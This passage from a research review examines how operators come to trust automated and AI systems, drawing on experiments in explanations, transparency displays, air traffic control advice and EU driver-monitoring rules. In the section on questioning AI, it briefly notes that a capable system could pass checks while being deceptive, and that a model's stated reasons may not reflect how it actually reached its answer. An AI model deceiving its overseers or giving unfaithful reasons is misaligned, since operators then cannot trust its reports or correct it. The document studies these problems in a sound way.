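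The 60% is weak evidence of how well the two members have been communicating. They scored eight and seven out of ten, so they could only have shared five, six or seven correct answers, and they would have shared 5.6 on average if their correct answers were unrelated. Ten questions are also a small sample. If they were randomly selected from many possible questions, the 95% confidence interval around 60% would run from about 26% to 88%, so researchers need many pauses to learn much about a particular team.

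Scoring agreement would be a mistake, because the person and the machine can agree on a wrong answer. If they give the same wrong answer to the tenth item, they agree on seven items but are both right about only six. The Patriot crew agreed with their computer that the Tornado was a missile, which would have raised the team's score on a measure of agreement. The items also differ in importance. The captain of Flight 006 could have answered nine out of ten reasonable questions correctly and missed only the position of the control wheel.

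Pausing has drawbacks even with people. It interrupts the task, and it partly measures what they remember once the displays go blank. An operator may know exactly where to find a figure without having memorised it.

A machine does not have this problem with memory, and researchers can read the values that conventional software has stored. The log from the Uber car shows that the software located the object correctly from 5.6 seconds before impact, misidentified it throughout, and predicted its path wrongly until 1.2 seconds before impact.

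It is less clear whether the pedestrian's earlier positions should count as part of the Uber system's situation awareness. Investigators could recover this data, but the path-prediction software did not use it after each change in her classification. A sensible rule would count only information that can affect the machine's decision. Researchers can test this by changing the stored value, running the same moment again and checking whether the planned action changes. This requires a simulator and access to the software, which an airline or army that buys a system may not have.

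Some questions have no corresponding value in the machine. The autopilots at Nagoya, for example, had no value for what the crew was trying to do. Leaving out such questions as unfair would inflate the team's scores. If the two items that only the person had right in the example were of this kind, leaving them out would raise the machine's score from 70% to 88% and the shared score from 60% to 75%, with no change in the information either held.

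Researchers can put the questions to language models in ordinary words, but this brings back the doubts about whether the answers are faithful. The question itself may also supply information. A model asked whether the pedestrian is crossing the road may work out that she is, even if it had not been tracking her until then. Researchers can question a copy of the model to avoid influencing the one doing the task, but the copy's answer still shows only what the model can work out when asked. A model may also plan without using information it has, as in Yin and colleagues' tests, so researchers would need to check a good score on the questions against what the model does when the simulation resumes.

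## Whether trust requires understanding

Operators usually have to decide whether to depend on a machine that they cannot examine the way a research team can in a simulator. They may know only that it has worked well so far. Some writers think a good record is not enough, and that a machine people cannot understand or predict does not merit trust in a critical role. Others reply that people trust pilots and surgeons on their records, without inspecting their brains. A recent proposal from military ethics is that operators need the kind of familiarity a handler has with a working dog.

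### The case for requiring understanding

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation, argues that trust depends on expecting others to behave both as we predict and as they should. It holds that neural networks with trillions of parameters meet neither expectation. If a self-driving car has to choose between hitting a child and swerving in a way that may injure its passengers, nobody can look inside it afterwards and find the reason for its choice, whereas a human driver could at least offer one.

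The usual safeguard is a person who approves each decision or can interrupt it. The essayist doubts this will last, because AI systems nested inside other AI systems will decide too quickly for anyone to step in. Researchers should therefore learn to explain these systems, and to make them act as people expect, before human intervention becomes impossible.

The weak step in this argument is inferring that a machine is unpredictable because it is unexplained. People can sometimes predict a machine that they cannot explain, as the tower controllers did with Autoland. The human driver's explanation is also less reliable than it seems, since people often explain their own behaviour wrongly. The argument is much stronger for untested situations, where predictions have to rest on something other than past results, most obviously knowledge of how the machine works.

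### The case for a good record

Galois' *Should It Be Easier to Trust Machines or Harder to Trust Humans?*, a company blog post based on a 2021 talk, uses the example of a driving licence. The examiner watches the learner drive but does not ask for the reasons behind every decision. If the learner passes, everyone else shares the road with them. On this view, it is a double standard to demand explanations from a machine with an equally good record.

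Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, makes a similar complaint about military decisions. In Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in the area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this led them to see danger where there was none. In Kunduz in 2015, an American aircrew about to fire on a hospital asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. The attack killed about 40 civilians.

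Kovite argues that a well-designed machine would be less prone to such reasoning, and that its decisions might be easier to inspect and correct. The Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado is a reason to be cautious about this hope for future machines. The Kunduz case also partly favors human decision-makers. The crew got a bad reason, but they could ask for it, and anyone who reads the exchange can see what was wrong with it.

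Neither source concludes that a track record alone is enough for trust. Kovite wants machines that explain themselves. The Galois post concludes that people trust learner drivers because learners can be taught. An instructor can point out a pedestrian on a crossing, and the learner will recognise the next one. A language model can now take the same instruction, but it may not recognise the next pedestrian as dependably.

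This is also the best reply to the licence example. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. A learner who can merge with traffic can also tell a pedestrian from a shadow, so the examiner doesn't need to check. The leading models' uneven results on easy questions suggest that a machine's successes are a poorer guide to what else it can do, so its record has to be much longer. It takes about 30,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If one use in 100 takes place in fog, that record includes only about 300 uses in fog, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% in fog but not a lower one. A software update may then change the machine, and the earlier record may no longer apply.

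People can question a colleague as well as look at their record. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, point out that we ask one another for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and bring up what the other person said yesterday. They propose questioning AI in the same way throughout its use, as well as testing it before release. But they accept that a capable system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable or deceptive. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and in an emergency there is no time to question it.

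### Familiarity without transparency

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI in war think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see how the dog makes decisions, but develops a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. Wood adds that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

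Under the proposal, handlers join while the system is still in training, learn what data is used, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler judges whether conditions suit the system, can refuse to use it, and is responsible for what it does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

Wood denies that trust requires transparency, partly because trust has several components. Drawing on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood separates trust that something is capable and reliable from trust that it is sincere and ethical. An opaque weapon that works in every test can earn trust in its capability and reliability. If it also holds back when civilians are near, people might even call it ethical, though the word fits awkwardly. Trust in its sincerity is harder to earn, since a machine can show signs of sincerity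 without being sincere.

Wood's handlers would still understand quite a lot. Someone who knows the training data and has spent weeks breaking the system has good grounds for predicting when it will fail. Wood gives up the demand that anyone be able to explain each decision. The disagreement with the Scientific American essay is therefore smaller than it first appears, because both call for operators who can predict the machine.

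Some evidence suggests that practice helps with this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people used an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether it was right. They improved over successive trials, even when the researchers had inverted the display so that it was systematically misleading. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an ethnographic study of British air traffic control, concludes that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of software agents. It treats the controllers' trust as one element of a wider "trust architecture" that keeps the system safe.

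The dog analogy is weakest for anticipating failures, which is where it matters most. A handler can usually see that a dog is frightened, but a machine may give wrong answers in exactly the same way as right ones. A handler also needs to experience failures to develop a feel for what precedes them, and a machine good enough for a critical job rarely fails. If it fails once in 500 uses, a handler who practises with it 1,000 times will see about two failures, which is hardly enough. Deliberately trying to break the machine produces more failures, but only of the kinds somebody thought to test for.

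Wood acknowledges other differences. An AI may run on many networked weapons at once and repeat the same mistake on all of them, and an enemy can jam it or poison its training data. Wood also concedes that owners who know their pets well do not always predict their behaviour well. That concession is serious because an operator who comes to trust a machine more without predicting it better is less safe.

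### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Wood wants handlers to regard these systems as teammates, but denies that the systems are agents or that machines really act at all. The aim is to influence handlers' attitudes, because Wood fears that people who think of an AI as a tool will expect it to be as predictable as a hammer.

Many people object to the word "teammate" because it implies qualities a machine lacks. A human teammate wants the team to succeed, can be blamed for letting it down, and has a claim on the others' loyalty. Someone who takes the word seriously may trust a machine more than its performance justifies, or take risks for its sake. Wood gives some good evidence for this worry. One bomb-disposal soldier brought a broken robot to the repair shop with tears in his eyes, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Wood suggests pairing the handler with a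 program that can move from one vehicle to another, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a vehicle is lost.

The objection to the word "team" seems right, but it barely weakens the proposal. Joint training, the right to refuse and clear responsibility would be just as useful if everyone called the AI equipment. Calling something a tool also doesn't make people treat it as simple. Pilots know that an aircraft is a machine, and they spend years learning how it can go wrong. Saying that people and machines form a team is harmless if it means only that they share a task.

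### What an overall record leaves out

Suppose a machine that identifies obstacles is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in fog, while its operator is right 80% of the time with or without fog. An operator who knows only the machine's overall record will rely on it even in fog, which lowers accuracy there from 80% to 60% and doubles the number of errors.

If a tenth of the decisions take place in fog, the machine must be right about 98.9% of the time in clear weather to reach 95% overall. The results are then:

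| Who decides | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, always | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The machine, always | 98.9% | 60% | 95% |
| The machine in clear weather, the person in fog | 98.9% | 80% | 97% |

The two-point difference means that errors fall from five in 100 decisions to three. The difference also grows with the amount of fog. In a winter when 30% of decisions take place in fog, the machine alone would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 93% for an operator who knows when to take over. The 95% figure depended on the weather during the tests as well as on the machine.

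An operator whose machine often fails in fog can calibrate her trust without understanding how it works, as long as its record lists fog separately. The standard argument that calibrated trust requires understanding overlooks this. Knowing *why* the machine fails in fog becomes important when she meets something the record doesn't cover, such as smoke. If she knows that it relies on a camera, she will expect smoke to be about as bad as fog, whereas she has less reason to worry if it relies on radar. Understanding the machine allows her to extend its record to new conditions, though she may still extend it wrongly.

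Experiments support giving people a more detailed record of a model's performance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies with 225 participants in three domains. Telling people how a model performed on particular kinds of cases helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), where the aid was only 60% accurate, information about the conditions also gave people a better idea of its limits.

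### A partner that people disliked

People can distrust a machine even when it performs as well as one they prefer. The best-known example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a few kinds of hint. In 2021 Ho Chit Siu's group had 29 people play with two computer partners. One followed rules written by a programmer, and the other was a neural network whose training was meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

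Scores with the two partners did not differ detectably, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and said they trusted and understood it more. One player scored 70 points over three games with the learned partner and 35 with the rule-based one, but still strongly preferred the rule-based one. Another player, who had given the learned partner several hints, complained that "he just throws it away". Experienced players disliked the learned partner most, while novices rated the two about the same.

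Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and a wider range of partners. Participants rated some newer learned partners highest, so people do not object to learned partners as such. They gave the two partners from 2021 similar ratings this time. The results may differ because most players in the first experiment considered themselves experienced.

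The team's score was again a weak guide to how much people liked a partner. When a partner that moved at random was excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seem to have mattered more. Players could press a button to mark a questionable move, and in 43% of the cases where they marked a played card, the partner should have known it could not play that card. Some of the dislike may therefore have been a reasonable response to bad moves rather than a failure to understand good ones.

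Hanabi players had to keep playing with a partner they disliked, which may be why their scores did not fall. Air traffic controllers can ignore software they dislike, and their history of refusing automated advice suggests they often would.

### Whether people and machines do better together

A team could also fail because its members trust each other too much. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

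In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and people with the AI scored 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Discussing this experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an operator's understanding of the task may matter as much as their understanding of the machine.

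That review mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that teams have got worse.

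This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Even if the explanations caused the gains, they may not have improved people's understanding. When the AI performs better than the person, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will tend to raise their scores.

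### Whether explanations improve reliance or only raise it

Researchers separate persuasion from understanding by looking at what people do when the machine is right and when it is wrong. An explanation that improves understanding should help in both cases. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an early study with more than 1,500 participants, found that explanations helped people when the machine was right but made them do worse when it was wrong. Overall, explanations helped no more than showing the machine's confidence.

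More recent experiments have had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions and a language model's answers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. The table shows how often participants made the correct decision.

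| Experiment | What people saw | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Advice without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| | Advice with explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

In both experiments, explanations made people follow correct advice more often but didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The small drop in rejections of wrong advice in the car experiment could be due to chance. Average accuracy in the four groups of car judges ranged from 62% to 67%, so every group would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. Explanations raised their scores by making them agree with it slightly more often.

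In fog, where the operator is right 80% of the time and the machine 60%, the same effect would be harmful. An explanation that merely made the operator agree with the machine more often would lose the team an average of two correct decisions for every ten it shifted to the machine.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a task closer to safety-critical work. In the experiment, 57 people with some background in AI checked 20 alerts about attacks on drones, and the detector was right about 14 of them. Participants' accuracy was 62% without explanations, 74% with a dashboard of explanations and 71% with a chatbot that drew on the same methods. But when the detector was wrong and participants had started with the right answer, they kept it 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the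 dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Fluent conversation seems to have made the detector's mistakes easier to accept.

Checkable evidence has helped people more than explanations have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, their figures imply that sources alone work better than an explanation alone unless the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Where accepting a wrong answer is worse, as it often is in safety-critical work, the threshold would be higher. However, these sources were mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

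*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people inspect the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about data. The citations tended to make correct claims more believable and incorrect ones less so. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This is a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have sought out the evidence.

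Professionals may benefit more from seeing a machine's reasons because they can compare them with their own. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic and could see which aircraft each agent was taking into account. They noticed that one agent treated as a concern an aircraft that was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". Their trust also fell when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The controllers needed to see how the agents decided in order to trust them, but what they saw sometimes gave them good reasons not to. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only watching, so nobody yet knows whether they would have picked the right suggestions to reject while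 handling the traffic themselves.

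## Displays that show the machine's state, reasons and plans

The controllers objected to an agent treating a 12-knot overtake as a problem, which they could do only because a display had been designed to show them the aircraft it was taking into account. No display has room for everything, so designers need a way to choose what to show. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a popular guide from the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts the information a machine can give its operator into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

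### Three levels of information

Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasons, including its constraints. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are. These levels of transparency are independent, so a display could give predictions without reasons, whereas in Endsley's model each level of awareness builds on the one below.

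Suppose a drone is on its way to photograph a bridge and proposes a longer route to the north:

| Level | What the display shows | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flying to the bridge, 52% battery, proposes to turn north in 40 seconds | Tell that the turn is part of a plan and not a fault |
| 2 | Fog reported on the direct route, airspace closed to the south | Compare the reasons with what she knows, such as that the southern airspace reopened this morning |
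| 3 | Arrival at 14:22 with 18% battery, give or take 5 points, against a required reserve of 15% | Decide whether the risk is acceptable |

If the 5 points are a standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, the drone has about a 27% chance of arriving below its reserve. A display that showed only the 18% would look reassuring despite this risk.

The levels also help describe what was missing in earlier cases. The King Air and Flight 006 crews both lacked level 3 information about the limits of their automation. Nagoya fits less well, because the cockpit did display the stabiliser's position, but not where the pilots were looking, and the model doesn't cover where information should be placed.

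*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later, two-way version. The person also tells the machine her goals, reasons and predictions, and each side keeps the other informed about who is responsible for which task. If the drone's operator replies that the southern airspace has reopened, she removes one of the drone's constraints. The drone then makes a new plan, which leads to a new prediction, and she may respond to that too. The person can change the machine's decision directly, but the machine can only give her information that may change hers.

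In principle, this would give the machine a representation of what the crew wants, which the autopilots at Nagoya lacked. But the 2018 paper had no experiments on the human half of the exchange, which is harder because a busy operator has to find time to tell the machine things. The paper suggested a chat box, which at the time would have needed either a lot of operator training or much better language software. Language models have largely solved the software problem, but typing still takes time and attention.

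### Working out what to show

Almost any fact about a machine fits into one of the three levels, so a designer still has to choose which facts to show. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the task instead. The designer lists the subtasks and what each one requires, such as knowledge, a sensor or the strength to lift something. For each subtask, the designer then judges how well the person or machine doing it can manage alone, and whether the other could help. Help is necessary if the performer can't do the subtask alone, and optional if it would just make the work faster or more reliable.

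Each dependence the designer decides to support creates three kinds of requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. Directability means each party can influence what the other does through commands, suggestions or warnings.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can drive around obstacles but can't reliably tell which ones it could drive over. A person who sees the obstacle can tell, so the robot has to send her a picture (observability). Her answer has to affect what the robot does (directability), and she has to be able to count on it to ask before going ahead (predictability). The robot's original designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered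 in time, the robot decided for itself.

The same analysis works for Flight 006. The autopilot depended on the captain to use the rudder, so he needed to see how much of the control wheel's travel was left and to know that a warning would come before the travel ran out. The analysis picks out one value from the hundreds that a cockpit could display, although the right subtasks are easier to list after an accident.

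Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The operator could recognise the hose better than any software the team might write, but could not help the robot balance, because every signal took at least half a second. The robot could not check its own grip, and its hand hid the hose from its camera. The team therefore built a three-dimensional view that the operator could turn to any angle. Operators turned it an average of 34 times per hose task.

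The team first tried to automate the grasp with a fixed script, which failed repeatedly because it gave the operator no chance to check the grip. The final version displayed each step in advance and let the operator change, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them.

The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams differed in many other ways. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer might have thought of the same features without it. The hose script is better evidence for their main point, that automating a subtask can remove a check that someone relied on. They also warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. The aim is to show enough to support the dependencies the designer has chosen.

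### Accuracy, speed and workload

Experiments on the Army's model mostly don't support the usual worry that fuller displays overload people, though they suggest that some additions are harmful. In one, people watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood its reasons and predicted its actions better when the display covered all three levels, and they reported no extra workload. Information about the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. In two others, students chose between plans that software had proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. Both times they chose best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but in the second experiment they took longer.

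The clearest harm came from adding one small detail to the display, the age of a report. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy with software that recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third group saw the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason made people less complacent and improved their choices. When the age was added, they did about as badly as people who had seen no reason, and they trusted the software more.

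The age of a weather report matters because fog may clear in an hour, but participants had no easy way to tell how much difference an hour should make. This looks more like confusion about what one item meant than overload from the amount of text. "Fog reported 1 hour ago, may have cleared" might have worked better. In a second experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, giving reasons no longer helped much and seemed to hurt people who were prone to complacency.

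Reviews disagree about the average effect of transparency. Narrative reviews, including *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), generally associate it with better use of automation and little extra time or workload. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled their own group's experiments and found that transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, with lower workload.

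One explanation for the difference is that Tatasciore's group always uses a similar task, in which the display is unusually good at exposing mistakes. Participants choose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily an enemy could detect them. Software recommends one, and the fuller display shows how it calculated each score. If the software has left out the rain on one vehicle's route, the graph has no rain symbol, and the participant can find the error by comparing the graph with the map. A display of the software's confidence gives the participant nothing to check against the map. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which used the same kind of task, fuller displays made people more accurate but confidence information did not.

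### Showing a robot's guess about its user

A display can also reveal what the machine believes about the person, and this may be its most useful content when the machine has to infer her goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm. The robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it, by blending their input with its own:

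motion = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's input

where α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. If α is 0.7 and the guess is wrong, the robot's input towards the wrong object counts for more than twice as much as the person's, and without a display she may not know why the arm is resisting her.

The researchers kept the guessing and the blending fixed and changed only the feedback. One screen display put a box around the object the robot had guessed, and another put boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each. Two spoken versions gave roughly the same information. With each of the four, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no feedback. Since the software was the same throughout, the improvement must have come from people steering differently once they knew what the robot had guessed.

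Belsare and colleagues found no significant differences among the four kinds of feedback in these measures, although 25 people are too few to rule out modest ones. Preferences depended on the task. When people put groceries on shelves, 52% preferred the screen with all the confidence scores. In a more cluttered recycling task, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" in the second task. In that task, the single box was also the only feedback that significantly increased trust. Hardly anyone liked having the robot read out its confidence scores, perhaps because a voice is harder to ignore than a number on a screen.

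The university participants were only moving bottles and boxes, so a wrong guess delayed them by a few seconds. Still, the study suggests a simple partial remedy for the problem that behaviour often fits several goals. The machine doesn't have to infer the right goal every time if the person can see its guess and correct it before it matters.

### Personal advice and fuller explanations in air traffic control

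Another approach is to have the machine solve problems as its user would, so that its decisions need less explaining. In the experiment in which Irish controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, the matching advice was a recording of the controller's earlier solution. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tried to generate matching advice with machine learning. They recruited 34 experienced controllers and kept the data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

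Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios repeated six times each. The researchers trained neural networks to sort the solutions into 16 categories, such as turning a particular aircraft 11 to 15 degrees to the right. The personal networks, with only about two examples per category, were too unstable to use, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. More data might not have fully solved the problem, because most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two aircraft. A network trained on everyone's solutions worked adequately, with 720 examples in Italy and 1,296 for the Swedish version, which reused the Italian data.

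Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and advised them on conflicts. The advice came from the controller's personal model, from the group network, or from an optimiser designed to keep aircraft safely apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' habits. The simplest of the three displays showed a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest added a written explanation as well, including the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller faced the same two conflicts nine times, once with each combination of advice and display.

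The source of the advice clearly affected how controllers responded, but not in a consistent direction:

| Conflict | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, second | Depended on the display | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimised advice and 1.62 with personal advice. They also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice modelled on them. The personal models may not have matched the controllers well, since each was based on only six attempts at a conflict. The controllers may also have misjudged their own habits, as those in the earlier experiments did.

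The optimiser also differed between the countries. In Italy it gave advice 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles. In Sweden it gave advice after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. Swedish controllers may have disliked its advice on the second conflict because of the timing and separation, not because it didn't reflect their preferences. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones.

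Fuller displays had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. Acceptance tended to be slightly lower with fuller displays. In the second Italian conflict, more explanation increased agreement with the group's advice but reduced agreement with the other two kinds of advice.

Westin and colleagues think the explanation is the separation that each controller prefers. A controller who likes to keep aircraft eight miles apart may accept a heading, but change it once the text shows that the advice aims for ten. To test this, they compared the half of the controllers whose habits were closest to the optimised advice with the other half. In the second Italian conflict with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles.

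This theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that example suggests. With seven measures, four conflicts and three displays, there are 84 possible comparisons between groups of only seven or nine people, and about four would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, ten of them in the expected direction, so there is probably a real effect, but any single result could be due to chance.

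If the theory is right, the fuller display worked even when acceptance fell, because it helped controllers notice something they disagreed with. The trial can't show whether their changes were improvements. None of the seven measures recorded whether controllers caught bad advice, and the Italian controllers could modify advice but not reject it outright. One practical suggestion from the work is to let controllers set the separation they want and leave the rest to the optimiser. This would be much easier than learning a controller's whole personal style from a few dozen inconsistent examples.

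### When the display makes wrong advice persuasive

For safety, rejecting bad advice matters more than agreeing with the machine, and average accuracy can hide how often operators do it. Suppose software is right 80% of the time, and its operator accepts 85% of the good advice and rejects 60% of the bad. She makes the right decision 80% of the time. If a fuller display leads her to accept 90% of the good advice but doesn't change how often she rejects the bad, her accuracy rises to 84%, but she still accepts eight bad recommendations in every hundred decisions.

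In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which transparency did not help people reject bad advice, and others in which it made them worse at doing so, as explanations did in the experiments on reliance. They suspected that a recommendation discourages people from checking the information that comes with it. To test this, they had 142 students choose between unmanned vehicles, giving them no, some or a lot of extra information, with or without a recommendation.

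As suspected, students were worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate when they also had a recommendation. But they chose vehicles faster and more accurately with one, and the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding recommendations would therefore be a poor general rule, though it might still make sense where a rare bad one could be disastrous and the operator has time to work out her own answer.

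Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose whether to see the fuller display, reasoning that people who ask for an explanation will read it. Participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. In these experiments the fuller display did not improve accuracy even when everyone had it, so there was little benefit for choice to increase.

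*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that people relied more on an AI when they could see its intermediate steps. Slowing them down by making them work through the decision one step at a time reduced over-reliance, but they then rejected too much good advice.

### Time to read the display

These displays can help only if the operator has time to look at them, and many emergencies leave less than 12 seconds. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. Fuller displays improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

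Operators can take in some of this information before or after a task instead of during it. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes a review session after a practice run with two self-driving ground vehicles. One version of the review replayed the road and obstacles, with colours marking what the automation was doing, alongside a record of the person's own steering. Such a review suits level 2 information (the machine's reasons), because an operator who has learned why a vehicle requests help doesn't need to read the reason every time.

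Timing can also affect how people weigh advice. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites evidence that people anchor less on an AI's advice if they see it after making their own assessment. That order would make sense for planning a drone's route, but not for a collision warning.

The experiments suggest that when people have only seconds to respond, a display should show very little, perhaps only the machine's current goal and how much control it has left. The captain of Flight 006 would have had time to act on such a gauge. But even a perfect dashboard display would not have helped the operator in Tempe unless the car had also detected that she was not looking at it.

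## Systems that monitor the human operator

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). This is an example of operator monitoring, in which a machine measures a person's attention, condition or performance. Such monitoring could supply some of the information about people that Autoland and Uber's test car lacked. But a monitor uses something fairly easy to measure, such as where the driver's eyes are pointing, to estimate something much harder to measure, such as whether the driver would notice a pedestrian.

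### From a camera image to a warning

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) specify how a car must use the driver's gaze to trigger warnings. The system detects where the driver is looking, usually with a camera facing the driver, and assigns the gaze to a zone. One zone covers the windscreen and windows, with a 10° margin around them. The zone that triggers warnings starts 30° below the driver's eye level and includes places such as the lap.

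A timer runs while the driver looks into the lower zone. At 50 km/h or more, the system must give a warning after 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds, and difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. A flick of the eyes lasting less than a twentieth of a second does not reset the timer. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it may get stronger until the driver looks up.

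In Tempe, where the operator looked down six seconds before the crash, a warning under this rule would have left her about 2.5 seconds.

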